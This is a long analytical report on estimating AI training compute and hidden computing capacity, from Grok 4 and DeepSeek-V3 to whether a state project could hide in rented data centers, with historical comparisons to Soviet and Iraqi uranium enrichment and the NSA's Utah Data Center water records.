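xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing its training compute. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and in mid-2026 still listed it as the largest known training run. To estimate the hardware, Epoch started from what it knew about xAI's previous model, Grok 3, and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. The result was 246 million H100-hours, equal to 100,000 chips working for 102 days or 200,000 chips for 51.

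The two figures give a utilisation of 29 per cent if xAI trained at 8-bit precision. At 16-bit precision it would have been 57 per cent, well above Denain and Wu's range, though they chose that range for a chip with slower connections than the H100.

According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said it had used ten times as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. This ratio doesn't establish Grok 4's total training computation, which also depends on how much Grok 3 used. If reinforcement learning for Grok 3 took 1 per cent as much computation as its pre-training, and Grok 4's pre-training was on the same scale, the tenfold increase would add about 10 per cent to Grok 4's pre-training computation. If it took 10 per cent, reinforcement learning would have used as much computation as pre-training, doubling the total.

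Epoch acknowledges that xAI's statements are often vague and that its own estimate is very uncertain. It also estimates that the run cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity, but it calculated both from the 246 million hours, so they are not independent checks. A record of the electricity actually used could be an independent check. The 150 MW that Memphis's utility was supplying to Colossus 1 in May 2025 would take 86 days to deliver 310 GWh. But xAI was also running gas turbines, and a meter reading would not show whether the power had gone into one large run or many small ones.

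### GPT-5: more hardware, a smaller run

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. An analyst who assumed that a developer's largest run grows with its hardware would therefore have got the direction wrong for OpenAI that year.

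The explanation is post-training, the work done on a model after pre-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Then researchers found reinforcement learning methods that made extra post-training far more useful. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training tenfold without getting worse results. It gives the example of a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, but could reach the same performance with $20 million and $2 million.

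This explains how OpenAI could build a better model with less computation, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because post-training a larger model takes more experiments and more high-quality data, and Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding.

A lack of chips does not explain why GPT-5 departed from OpenAI's earlier practice of increasing training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation. Following that practice would have required roughly 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. By the formula, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024 could have done that in 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation, but only if every chip had been used for GPT-5.

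Much of the capacity went to experiments instead. Epoch cites projections that OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development (R&D) would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and thinks that GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that developers want to be sure they have the right method before they commit to a long and expensive run.

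Epoch inferred its conclusion about GPT-5 from prices, timing and the state of research, since OpenAI has published no training compute for either model. The inference is still more reliable than extrapolating from hardware, because it accounts for what OpenAI had reason to do with its chips.

### DeepSeek-V3: 2,048 chips and 50,000 chips

Unlike OpenAI and xAI, DeepSeek published most of the terms in the formula. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on that cluster. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $2 each, for a total cost of $5.576 million.

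The company also published the size of the model and its training data, so anyone can calculate the training compute without counting chips. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token. Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and a token is a short piece of text. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

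6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about 1/150 of Epoch's figure for Grok 4. It also implies that DeepSeek's utilisation was 17 to 23 per cent, depending on which published speed for the H800 is right. An analyst who knew the cluster and the dates but assumed 35 per cent would have overestimated the training compute by 50 per cent or more.

The $5.6 million figure drew great attention in January 2025 because many readers took it for the cost of the whole effort. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) replied that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, as well as H20s. They estimated that the servers cost $1.6 billion. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded it, and the two used them for trading, research, training and serving users.

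The two numbers are compatible because 2,048 is the number of chips used for a single run, while 50,000 is the total number the two companies could use for any purpose. DeepSeek said that its cost figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. Over a year, 50,000 chips provide 438 million chip-hours, so the final run of DeepSeek-V3 would have taken 0.6 per cent of that time.

The larger number is not necessarily correct. Patel and colleagues present it as their belief, and some of the later evidence is ambiguous. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that American officials said DeepSeek held "large volumes" of H100s obtained after export controls began, while Nvidia said the company had used lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek later acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and had used them to prepare for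 its next model, R1. Patel and colleagues had already written that High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021. DeepSeek's admission supports the claim that it had more chips than it had described, but not the total of 50,000.

DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would need about 3 MW at the power per chip that CoreWeave reported. The Federation of American Scientists excluded sites below 50 MW from its satellite study, so the study would have missed this cluster, which trained one of the most discussed models of that winter.

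### No firm figures for closed models of 2026

DeepSeek released its model openly, but most developers of the strongest models publish neither the model nor the details needed to calculate its training compute. Epoch AI therefore labels its estimates by quality. Its figure of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for ByteDance's Doubao-pro is "high-precision" because Epoch knew the number of parameters and the amount of data. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is "low-precision" because it relies on remarks that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". The figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, is "speculative" because Epoch reached it mainly by comparison with smaller models.

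In May 2026 Epoch noted that it had limited data on closed models after early 2025. The only public estimate for a closed 2026 model appears to be in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026), which suggests 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the pre-training of "probably Mythos 5, possibly GPT-5.5", from Anthropic and OpenAI respectively. Nesov starts from the memory of the server racks that run a model for customers. The racks must hold the model's parameters and read them fast enough to answer at an acceptable speed, which limits a 2026 model to about 10 trillion parameters, of which about 1.3 trillion are active for each token.

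Nesov's figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for Mythos 5 conflicts with Epoch's estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Opus 4. Nesov also writes that Mythos 5 probably used no more than four times the pre-training compute of Opus 4. On Epoch's estimate, that is at most 6 × 10²⁶, less than half of Nesov's figure. Either Epoch's estimate is too low or Nesov's is too high.

Oracle has said that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene, so outsiders know both the site and the type of chip. According to Epoch, the campus had two buildings running for most of the first half of 2026 and four from late May. If OpenAI used one building for 45 days at 15 per cent utilisation, the training compute was about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Four buildings for 120 days at 35 per cent would give 3.6 × 10²⁷, about 25 times as much.

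### How companies divide their capacity

Only a small share of computation goes into finished models at the companies that have disclosed enough to estimate it. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company | R&D computation | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
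| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. These shares are estimates, because Denain and Wu had to convert FLOP into dollars using the uncertain utilisation figures above. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's training total comes from one video model whose training compute they could only guess, and without that model the company's share falls to about 12 per cent.

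Epoch estimates that OpenAI split its computing capacity in 2025 about evenly between R&D and serving users. If final training runs still took a tenth of R&D capacity, they used about 5 per cent of the total that year.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The largest owners also rent. Meta signed large deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave from late 2025, although it owned about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity. Saleem reports in *SpaceX Locks Google Into A $920 Million-Per-Month Compute Deal After Anthropic* that Google, the biggest owner, agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, which disclosed the deal in a filing with American regulators.

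A Google data center might be used to train Google's own models, recommend YouTube videos or run a rival's workloads. Epoch found that Google planned to allocate just over half of its 2026 AI computing capacity to its cloud business, which serves outside customers but also runs Google's own models for companies. Epoch's estimates of how much computing capacity each laboratory was using at the end of 2025 are least precise where a parent company divides its chips among several activities.

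| Laboratory | H100e in use | 90% interval | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because it mostly used its own two sites in Memphis, and OpenAI's is fairly narrow because OpenAI disclosed its power. Even these figures depend on what counts as a laboratory's computing capacity. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch thinks that including those chips could raise OpenAI's total by about 25 per cent.

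Allocation can also change faster than buildings do. Anthropic rented Colossus 1 in May 2026, and its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* promised that it would have access to the site's capacity within the month and use it to serve paying subscribers. xAI had equipped the site to train Grok, but it would now run inference for a competitor's model. In posts quoted in Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026), Musk said that xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. He also reserved the right to take back the Colossus 1 capacity if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity.

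### A state project inside commercial data centers

A government that rented capacity in the same way could start using a site within weeks, without any construction for satellites to record. It would need only part of a campus. At 35 per cent utilisation, a run the size of Grok 4's takes about 100,000 H100e for three months. One of the eight buildings at Abilene has 127,000, so the other seven could go on serving OpenAI's customers.

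A whole research programme needs more computation than its final training run. A final run of Nesov's 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 240,000 H100e for 90 days. If that were a tenth of all R&D computation, as at OpenAI in 2024, the project would need about 600,000 H100e for a full year, or 60 per cent of Abilene's capacity. A state that took over a private laboratory might need less, because the laboratory would already have done many of the experiments. Denain and Wu suggest that companies copying the leaders can save computation in this way, though their evidence, from three companies, is weak.

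Counting chips by owner would not reveal a project of this size. Koopmanschap and Barten's limit of about a million H100e applies to chips without a known owner, but a state renting from Microsoft or Oracle would be using chips with a known owner. The five laboratories in the table used about 6 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that 12 to 16 million were operating worldwide by then, depending on how long chips take to install. Other users therefore had 6 to 10 million, which Epoch does not fully break down. Most of this capacity surely runs recommendation systems, smaller AI companies' models and ordinary cloud services, but a project using 600,000 H100e would be at most a tenth of it.

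A much larger project would be harder to hide, because it would have to take capacity away from paying customers. The market was already tight in 2026. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, blamed "difficulties with compute" after customers complained about usage limits. Epoch estimated that rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30 per cent by May. Berg and Ho's national project would need 27 million H100e, more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Companies that lost capacity on that scale would have to limit their services or raise their prices, and their customers would notice, even if nobody outside the government knew what the chips were being used for.

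## Soviet and Iraqi uranium enrichment: secret programmes judged by electricity

The Soviet Union and Iraq both built secret plants to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, and these plants needed far more electricity than an ordinary factory. The CIA estimated the main Soviet plant's power supply to within about 10 per cent, starting from a censored magazine photograph. In Iraq, analysts could see a plant with a 175 MW substation from the air but mistook it for another kind of facility.

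### Why enrichment used so much electricity

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the rest is mostly uranium-238. A bomb needs about 90 per cent uranium-235. The two isotopes behave the same way chemically, so a plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in mass. The Soviet plants first used gaseous diffusion, which *In Search of the Big Bang's Energy* describes in its account of the Siberian plant at Angarsk. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and push it through membranes with microscopic holes. Molecules containing uranium-235 are lighter and get through slightly more easily.

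Molecules containing uranium-235 and uranium-238 have masses of 349 and 352 respectively, so at the same temperature their average speeds differ by a factor of √(352/349), or 1.0043. One pass through a membrane can therefore raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43 per cent. Enriching natural uranium to 90 per cent uranium-235 means raising that ratio about 1,240 times, which takes at least 1,660 successive passes. The electricity is used mainly to run the compressors that push the gas through every stage, day and night.

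For a given enrichment technology, output is proportional to the power used, so an analyst who knew a diffusion plant's power and efficiency could calculate how much bomb material it made.

### A magazine photograph of the Urals grid

By the 1950s the CIA knew of three atomic sites in the Urals: a plutonium complex at Kyshtym, a diffusion plant at Verkh Neyvinsk and a closed area near Nizhnyaya Tura whose purpose was unclear. Soviet censors kept information about the region's electricity out of print, and American aircraft could not inspect the sites. The CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods* describes a plan to fly a B-25 bomber from Iran over the Urals and ditch it beside an aircraft carrier. Secretary of State Dean Acheson rejected the plan in December 1949.

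*The Decryption of a Picture*, a secret CIA article by Henry Lowenhaupt that the agency released in 1994, is the main account of what analysts did instead. In August 1958 his colleague Charles Reeves, who had once controlled Boston's power supply, showed him a picture from the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* of a control room in Sverdlovsk, with a wall diagram of power stations, transmission lines and substations. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the edges.

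Reeves started with a long panel, which he recognised as the Kama hydroelectric station because its lines were connected in the same pattern as in a diagram he had seen in a Soviet trade journal. According to published reports, two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a substation south of Sverdlovsk, so he could identify the substation's panel and then the ones beyond it. To test his reading of the symbols, he counted the dots on two panels that he took for power stations. They had eight and five dots, the same as the numbers of generators a British delegation had seen at those stations in 1957.

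The rest of the work took Reeves about five months. He used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, about 25 local photographs, and pictures from camera balloons. The most useful clue was in a book celebrating 40 years of electric power in the Urals, which gave the length of the first 220-kilovolt line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway and reached only Verkh Neyvinsk, well short of Sverdlovsk. A balloon photograph showed that the line also bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil. The large power station at its northern end therefore existed to supply the atomic sites.

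In April 1959 Reeves estimated the power supply to Verkh Neyvinsk at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 per cent, about half of what the American enrichment site at Oak Ridge used. He estimated 150 MW for the plutonium site, plus or minus 30 per cent, and up to 100 MW for the unidentified complex.

CIA economists were working on the same problem by estimating how much electricity the region generated and subtracting what ordinary industry and households would use. With this method, a small error in the regional total could cause a large error in the result. A declassified CIA report on satellite photographs put generating capacity in the Urals at about 6,500 MW. An error of 10 per cent in that total would be 650 MW, more than half of Reeves's figure for the whole plant. Reeves could be more accurate because he traced the power lines that ended at the plant.

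In July 1959 a U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk, and the CIA concluded that the earlier estimate of the plant's power use was about 10 per cent too high, which implies a true figure near 900 MW. The agreement is impressive, but the check was another CIA estimate based on aerial photographs, not a Soviet record of consumption. Cloud prevented the plane from checking the estimate for Kyshtym.

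### From megawatts to uranium

The CIA was much less successful at turning power into output. Separative work units (SWU) measure how much separating an enrichment plant does. *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (Podvig, 2011) estimates that the Verkh Neyvinsk plant, in the town now called Novouralsk, could do 0.9 million SWU a year at the end of 1957. Engineers then upgraded the machines, doubling the plant's capacity by 1962. Podvig's totals for the whole Soviet programme imply about 210 SWU for each kilogram of 90 per cent uranium. In 1959 the plant could therefore have made between 4.3 and 8.5 tonnes a year, enough for roughly 210 to 430 warheads at his figure of 20 kg each. Even with an exact figure for the plant's power use, an analyst would have needed to know how far the upgrade had gone to narrow that range.

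Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* quotes a 1965 American intelligence assessment that described the power estimates as reasonably accurate but the production estimates as very uncertain. The plants' efficiency depended on machinery inside the buildings, which neither photographs nor grid maps could show.

Soviet engineers were meanwhile replacing diffusion with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. Centrifuges need far less electricity than diffusion. A pilot plant with about 2,400 of them began working at Novouralsk in 1957. According to *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Bukharin, 2004), the first industrial centrifuges went into an existing diffusion building, so the change would have been invisible from above. By the time all four Soviet enrichment plants had finished switching,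 around 1990, electricity use had fallen tenfold while capacity had risen two to three times, so each unit of enrichment took 20 to 30 times less electricity.

Centrifuges use so little electricity that power use cannot reveal the capacity they add. According to Podvig, the first large centrifuge plant raised Novouralsk's capacity by about 40 per cent. If its machines were 20 times as efficient as diffusion, the site's electricity use would have risen by about 2 per cent. Even if those early machines were several times less efficient than later ones, the increase would have been smaller than the 15 per cent margin of error in Reeves's estimate.

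In July 1964 a joint estimate by the American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to be producing much uranium-235 with centrifuges. Bukharin treats this as a clear failure because he dates the large centrifuge plant to 1962–64. Podvig dates it to 1964–66. If Podvig is right, centrifuges were producing little when the estimate came out, and the agencies' mistake was to miss seven years of development and a plant that was about to open. Soviet officials worked to keep the programme hidden. When Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on it, went home and patented the design in the West, Moscow decided not to object because a complaint would have revealed its interest in centrifuges.

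Reeves measured the power of the third site in the Urals without knowing what the site did. The U-2 pictures led the CIA to identify it as a place for making and storing nuclear weapons. Podvig reports that the town, now called Lesnoy, had also housed an electromagnetic separation plant. In the early years, that plant finished enriching uranium that Novouralsk could bring only to 75 per cent. Iraq chose electromagnetic separation three decades later.

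### Tarmiya: visible but not recognised

Electromagnetic separation sends a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ions more sharply, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. The machines, called calutrons, need big magnets and a lot of power. The United States used them in the Manhattan Project and gave them up once diffusion worked. Davis and Kay explain in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the method suited Iraq because the country had cheap electricity and large hydroelectric stations that often stood idle. Both had been inspectors there for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks nuclear sites, and Kay had led three of its teams.

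Iraq built its main plant at Tarmiya, on the Tigris 45 km north of Baghdad, and began a copy at Ash Sharqat in the north. Tarmiya's central building measured about 80 by 120 metres. Two buildings beside it held about 130 transformers of 1 MW each, fed by the 175 MW substation. The complex cost an estimated $2–3 billion.

During the 1991 war, analysts listed Tarmiya as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory. Its importance became clear after an American plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. Heavy bombing followed, but the attackers still didn't know what the site was for.

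The main reason was that analysts had ruled out calutrons, which experts regarded as obsolete. Davis and Kay write that some found it hard to believe Iraq had relied on them even after inspectors began to uncover the evidence. The experts had not considered how far modern electronics could improve a design from the 1940s. Iraq used microprocessors and fibre optics to control the machines, and planned for them to run 55 per cent of the time.

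With calutrons excluded, centrifuges were an obvious candidate for a suspected enrichment plant, but they don't need 175 MW, which should have counted against that explanation. But much of the evidence was hard to see. The power lines into and around the site ran underground, so nobody could have traced them as Reeves traced the lines in the Urals, and the transformers were behind doors. Tarmiya also had no air defences or rings of fences, which analysts expect around an important military site. Inspectors later learned that the whole surrounding area was a military exclusion zone.

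The site was not using much power yet either, because only 8 of a planned 70 separators were running when the war began. If the 130 MW of transformer capacity was meant to be shared equally among all 70, those eight would have drawn about 15 MW. An analyst measuring actual consumption would have seen the load of a modest factory.

Iraq's purchases revealed little about its enrichment programme. It ordered the iron cores for its magnets from Europe as rough castings and finished them at home, and any laboratory could buy the other parts. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantity of these purchases should have alerted someone. IAEA inspectors checked only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, so they were not looking for a secret enrichment plant.

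After the war, Iraq told inspectors that Tarmiya made transformers. Thorne (1992), who led one of the inspection teams, reports in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the first visitors, in May 1991, noticed a huge electrical load and rows of identical distribution cabinets that did not fit this story. Veterans of the American calutron programme then studied photographs from the visit. At about the same time, a defector described a large electromagnetic project, and aerial pictures showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs that turned out to be magnets. Inspectors chased and photographed a convoy carrying the magnets at the end of June, and Iraq declared the programme on 7 July. Electricity was one clue among several, and it became useful only when people who knew calutrons saw photographs taken on the ground.

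Gsponer (2001), a researcher in Geneva, rejects the claim that nobody knew about Iraq's calutrons before the war. He says he had worked out by 1979 that Iraq intended to use them. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they began exploring the method only in 1982, though they had reasons to present the programme as a reaction to Israel's bombing of their reactor in 1981. Even if Gsponer was right about Iraq's intentions, nobody could have identified the buildings at Tarmiya from that alone.

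A wrong guess about the enrichment method would also have made any estimate of output badly wrong. The table uses Podvig's capacity figures for the Soviet plant and design figures for Tarmiya.

| Plant | Method | Power | 90% uranium per year | Output per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verkh Neyvinsk, 1959 | Diffusion | About 900 MW | 4,300–8,500 kg | 5–9 kg |
| Tarmiya, if completed | Electromagnetic | Up to 175 MW | 15–30 kg | 0.1–0.2 kg |

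An analyst who mistook Tarmiya for a Soviet-style diffusion plant would have overestimated its output by a factor of about 30 to 110.

Iraq's centrifuge work was even harder to recognise. *The Rashdiya Site* (2003), from the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, shows the country's main centrifuge site in a satellite image with two-metre resolution. The site was just outside Baghdad, but foreign governments did not learn its purpose before the war and so did not bomb it.

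### What carries over to AI

A data center's capacity, like a diffusion plant's, depends on its power and the efficiency of its equipment. Reeves counted lines and generators, much as analysts in Memphis used substations and gas turbines. Like centrifuges, new chips can get more output from the same power, though the gain is smaller, as in the newer buildings at Google's Omaha site.

Outsiders can judge an AI programme from its power use better than the CIA could judge Soviet enrichment, because Nvidia and Huawei disclose how fast their chips are, while Soviet engineers published nothing about the efficiency of their machines. If a state designed its own chips and kept their speed secret, foreign analysts would again have, as in 1965, a good power figure but a poor idea of what the power produced.

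Some Soviet methods of concealment would work for AI too. Bukharin quotes a 1945 letter in which Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, asked to move the first plutonium complex beside a lake. Lake water would cool the plant without cooling towers, whose steam could reveal its location. A data center cooled this way would have no rows of fans on the roof, so Epoch's cooling model, which relies on counting them, would not work.

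The comparison is weakest when inferring a site's purpose from its power use. In the Urals, Reeves could pick out the atomic sites on the diagram because they had big substations that no city needed and hardly any civilian activity could explain. In Iraq, the claim that Tarmiya made transformers lost credibility once inspectors saw how much power the site could take. Power capacity would not disprove a government's claim that its AI site was a commercial data center, since commercial data centers also need hundreds of megawatts. A 900 MW government campus would look like several of the commercial sites in Epoch's database.

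## The NSA's Utah Data Center: a secret agency's power and water use

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States government, built the Utah Data Center on a National Guard base near Bluffdale, about 25 miles south of Salt Lake City. The site was publicly known, unlike the enrichment plants in the Urals and Iraq, which outsiders had to discover. During construction the NSA published the size of the buildings and how much power and water they would need, but it would not disclose how much data they would hold or what the computers would do.

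### What the NSA published

Lux Ex Umbra's *Capacity of the Utah Data Center* (2013), a post on a blog about signals intelligence, collects the NSA's figures for the site. The buildings cover about a million square feet, but the four computer halls take up only 100,000. The NSA gave the electrical capacity as 65 MW of "technical load to the raised floor", which the post interprets as IT power. The agency expected to need 30 MW at opening and about 1.7 million gallons of water a day at full load.

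The blog used the water figure to estimate the whole site's power use. Cooling towers typically lose two gallons an hour for each ton of cooling, so 1.7 million gallons a day would support about 36,000 tons. Photographs showed 36 cooling-tower units, which matches that total if each provides 1,000 tons. Running that much cooling takes about 22 MW, and with other loads the site would draw 90 to 95 MW at its peak.

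Cost was a poorer guide to the data center's scale. National Geographic's *The NSA Data* (2013) put the cost at $1.2 billion, while an Associated Press report carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL put it at $1.7 billion. If these figures exclude the computers, Epoch's $12 million per megawatt for land, buildings and utility works would give 100 to 140 MW of IT power, about one and a half to two times the figure the NSA had published.

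### From yottabytes to exabytes

Many press reports claimed that the site would store a yottabyte (10²⁴ bytes, or a million exabytes). The number seems to come from an internal Defense Department report, quoted in The Salt Lake Tribune, that estimated storage needs "exceeding exabytes and possibly yottabytes". That estimate covered the whole American military network, including drone video, not the Utah building.

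DSHR's Blog (2013) compared the claimed yottabyte of storage with world production, which was less than 600 exabytes a year. At that rate, a yottabyte would have taken about 1,700 years to produce. William Binney, a former NSA technical director, gave a lower figure of 5 zettabytes (5,000 exabytes), according to Daily Kos' *Utah Data Center stores data between 1 exabyte and 1 yottabyte*.

KSL's *NSA center may hold less data than expected, blueprints show* reports that *Forbes* obtained blueprints of the site in July 2013 and showed them to Brewster Kahle, the engineer behind the Internet Archive. Kahle estimated that the site could store about 12 exabytes. He also estimated that large disk systems of the time needed about 4.2 MW of IT power per exabyte, so every claimed capacity can be compared with the site's 65 MW.

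| Source of the claim | Storage | IT power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Press reports | 1 yottabyte | 4,200,000 MW |
| Binney | 5 zettabytes | 21,000 MW |
| Kahle | 12 exabytes | 50 MW |
| Lux Ex Umbra | 7–10 exabytes | 29–42 MW |
| Paul Vixie, an internet engineer | Under 3 exabytes | Under 13 MW |

A site with the storage capacity Binney gave would have needed more power than all the AI sites in Epoch's database combined. Lux Ex Umbra suggests he was describing possible future growth, since he had put the site's capacity at "multiples of ten" exabytes in a 2012 legal declaration.

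Lux Ex Umbra reached a similar answer without the blueprints, using the published floor area. A well-planned hall needs 25 to 30 square feet per cabinet, including aisles, so the four halls could hold 3,300 to 4,000 cabinets. At 2.5 petabytes (0.0025 exabytes) each, the cabinets would store 8.3 to 10 exabytes.

The two methods agree partly because both assume that the halls were full of ordinary disks. Chris Gladwin of the storage company Cleversafe had projected that by 2014 or 2015 an exabyte would need only 1.1 MW, and at that rate the initial 30 MW would support 27 exabytes instead of 7. Rarely read tape can use as little as 1 per cent of the energy of disks, and Lux Ex Umbra allows that some tape could bring the total to 15 or 20 exabytes. If the NSA had given much of the power to processors, the storage would be smaller. The published data therefore ruled out the yottabyte, which was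 tens of thousands of times too large, but the most plausible figures could still be off by a factor of several.

### The dispute over the water records

Bluffdale sells the site its water. In December 2013 Nate Carlisle, a reporter at the *Salt Lake Tribune*, asked the city for its agreements and correspondence about the NSA and for records of daily water use. The Salt Lake Tribune (2014) reports that the city refused, citing a Utah law that protects records whose release would endanger government property or programmes, and the NSA's unwillingness to have the records released.

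Techdirt's *Utah State Records Committee Orders City Of Bluffdale To Reveal Data* (2014) quotes the NSA's argument that someone who knew the rate of water use "could ultimately determine the computing power and capabilities of the Utah Data Center", and from those deduce how much intelligence the agency was collecting and keeping. Bluffdale's attorney made the same argument to the State Records Committee, which heard appeals under Utah's open-records law at the time.

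Carlisle replied that Utah is the second most arid state and that residents had a stake in how much water the city sold and at what price. Gizmodo reports that the NSA's price was $2.05 per 1,000 gallons, while large customers usually paid $3.25. Carlisle also argued that the NSA's wishes were irrelevant because Bluffdale had created the records and held them.

In March 2014 the committee voted 5–0 for the *Tribune*. Utah State Archives' *State Records Committee Decisions & Orders* lists the case as "Appeal Granted", and DatacenterDynamics reports that members dismissed the security argument at the hearing. Bluffdale soon removed the committee from its appeals process. The city attorney said the change had nothing to do with the *Tribune*'s request, according to KSL's *Bluffdale to no longer defer to Utah records panel*.

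The NSA could refuse to release its own records, but the city held the water bills, and the agency could not stop a state panel from making them public. Harris and Harris had this kind of exposure in mind when they advised building a superintelligence project far from towns.

### What the bills showed

In April 2014, FOX 13's *Bluffdale releases water bill for NSA data center* and the Associated Press published monthly water-use figures. The table adds two later months from Standard-Examiner's *Yes, data centers use a lot of water* and The Salt Lake Tribune (2024). It converts water into heat at the rate used earlier for Colossus 1, roughly 100 MW per million gallons evaporated a day. This conversion treats all the water as evaporated.

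| Month | Gallons used | Heat removed if all evaporated |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | 3.8 million | 12 MW |
| April 2012 | 58,000 | 0.2 MW |
| July 2013 | 6.2 million | 20 MW |
| January 2014 | 4.9 million | 16 MW |
| February 2014 | 2.8 million | 10 MW |
| May 2022 | Nearly 13 million | 42 MW |
| June 2022 | 23.5 million | 78 MW |

The conversion fails badly for January 2012, when it gives 12 MW of heat at a site still about 20 months from its planned completion. Builders probably used the water, or engineers used it to fill and test pipes. Pete Ashdown, head of the local internet provider XMission, could not explain the early bills, since an empty warehouse needs no cooling.

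The 2013 and 2014 figures were more informative. The NSA refused to say whether the site was working after electrical problems delayed its opening in October 2013. MuckRock's *Calling the NSA's Bluffdale* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the site had "melted down" at least 10 times in 13 months. The water used in July could have removed only about 20 MW of heat, half of the 40 MW that Lux Ex Umbra expected the whole site to draw when it opened. James Bamford, who has written several books on the NSA, told the Associated Press that the site was probably not fully running.

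Mark Monroe, an engineer whose firm designs data centers, agreed but warned against comparing the bills with the 1.7 million gallons a day the city could deliver. He told Data Center Knowledge that engineers size a cooling system for the hottest hour of the hottest day, and that a fully loaded site might average 20 to 30 per cent of that peak. For Bluffdale, that would be 340,000 to 510,000 gallons a day. In the heat of July 2013, the site used 200,000 gallons a day.

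Monroe also thought the site needed evaporative cooling only in summer and could rely on outside air the rest of the year. This does not explain why water use rose to 4.9 million gallons in January 2014. The NSA may have been starting up new equipment that month or flushing its cooling system, but the two cannot be told apart from a water bill.

The bills also offer a clue to how much water the NSA planned to use. In early 2014 it was paying a contractual minimum of about $32,000 a month, far more than its use required. At $2.05 per 1,000 gallons, that would buy 15.6 million gallons a month, or about half a million a day, the top of Monroe's range for a full site. The calculation is only suggestive, because Bluffdale's city manager told FOX 13 that the amounts on the released bill did not match the rate the agency was getting.

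### Water as a measure of power

Later water use suggests that the site filled up. It used 128 million gallons in the year to May 2022 and, according to Grist, 126 million in the year to September 2025. Both are about 350,000 gallons a day, within Monroe's range for a fully loaded site.

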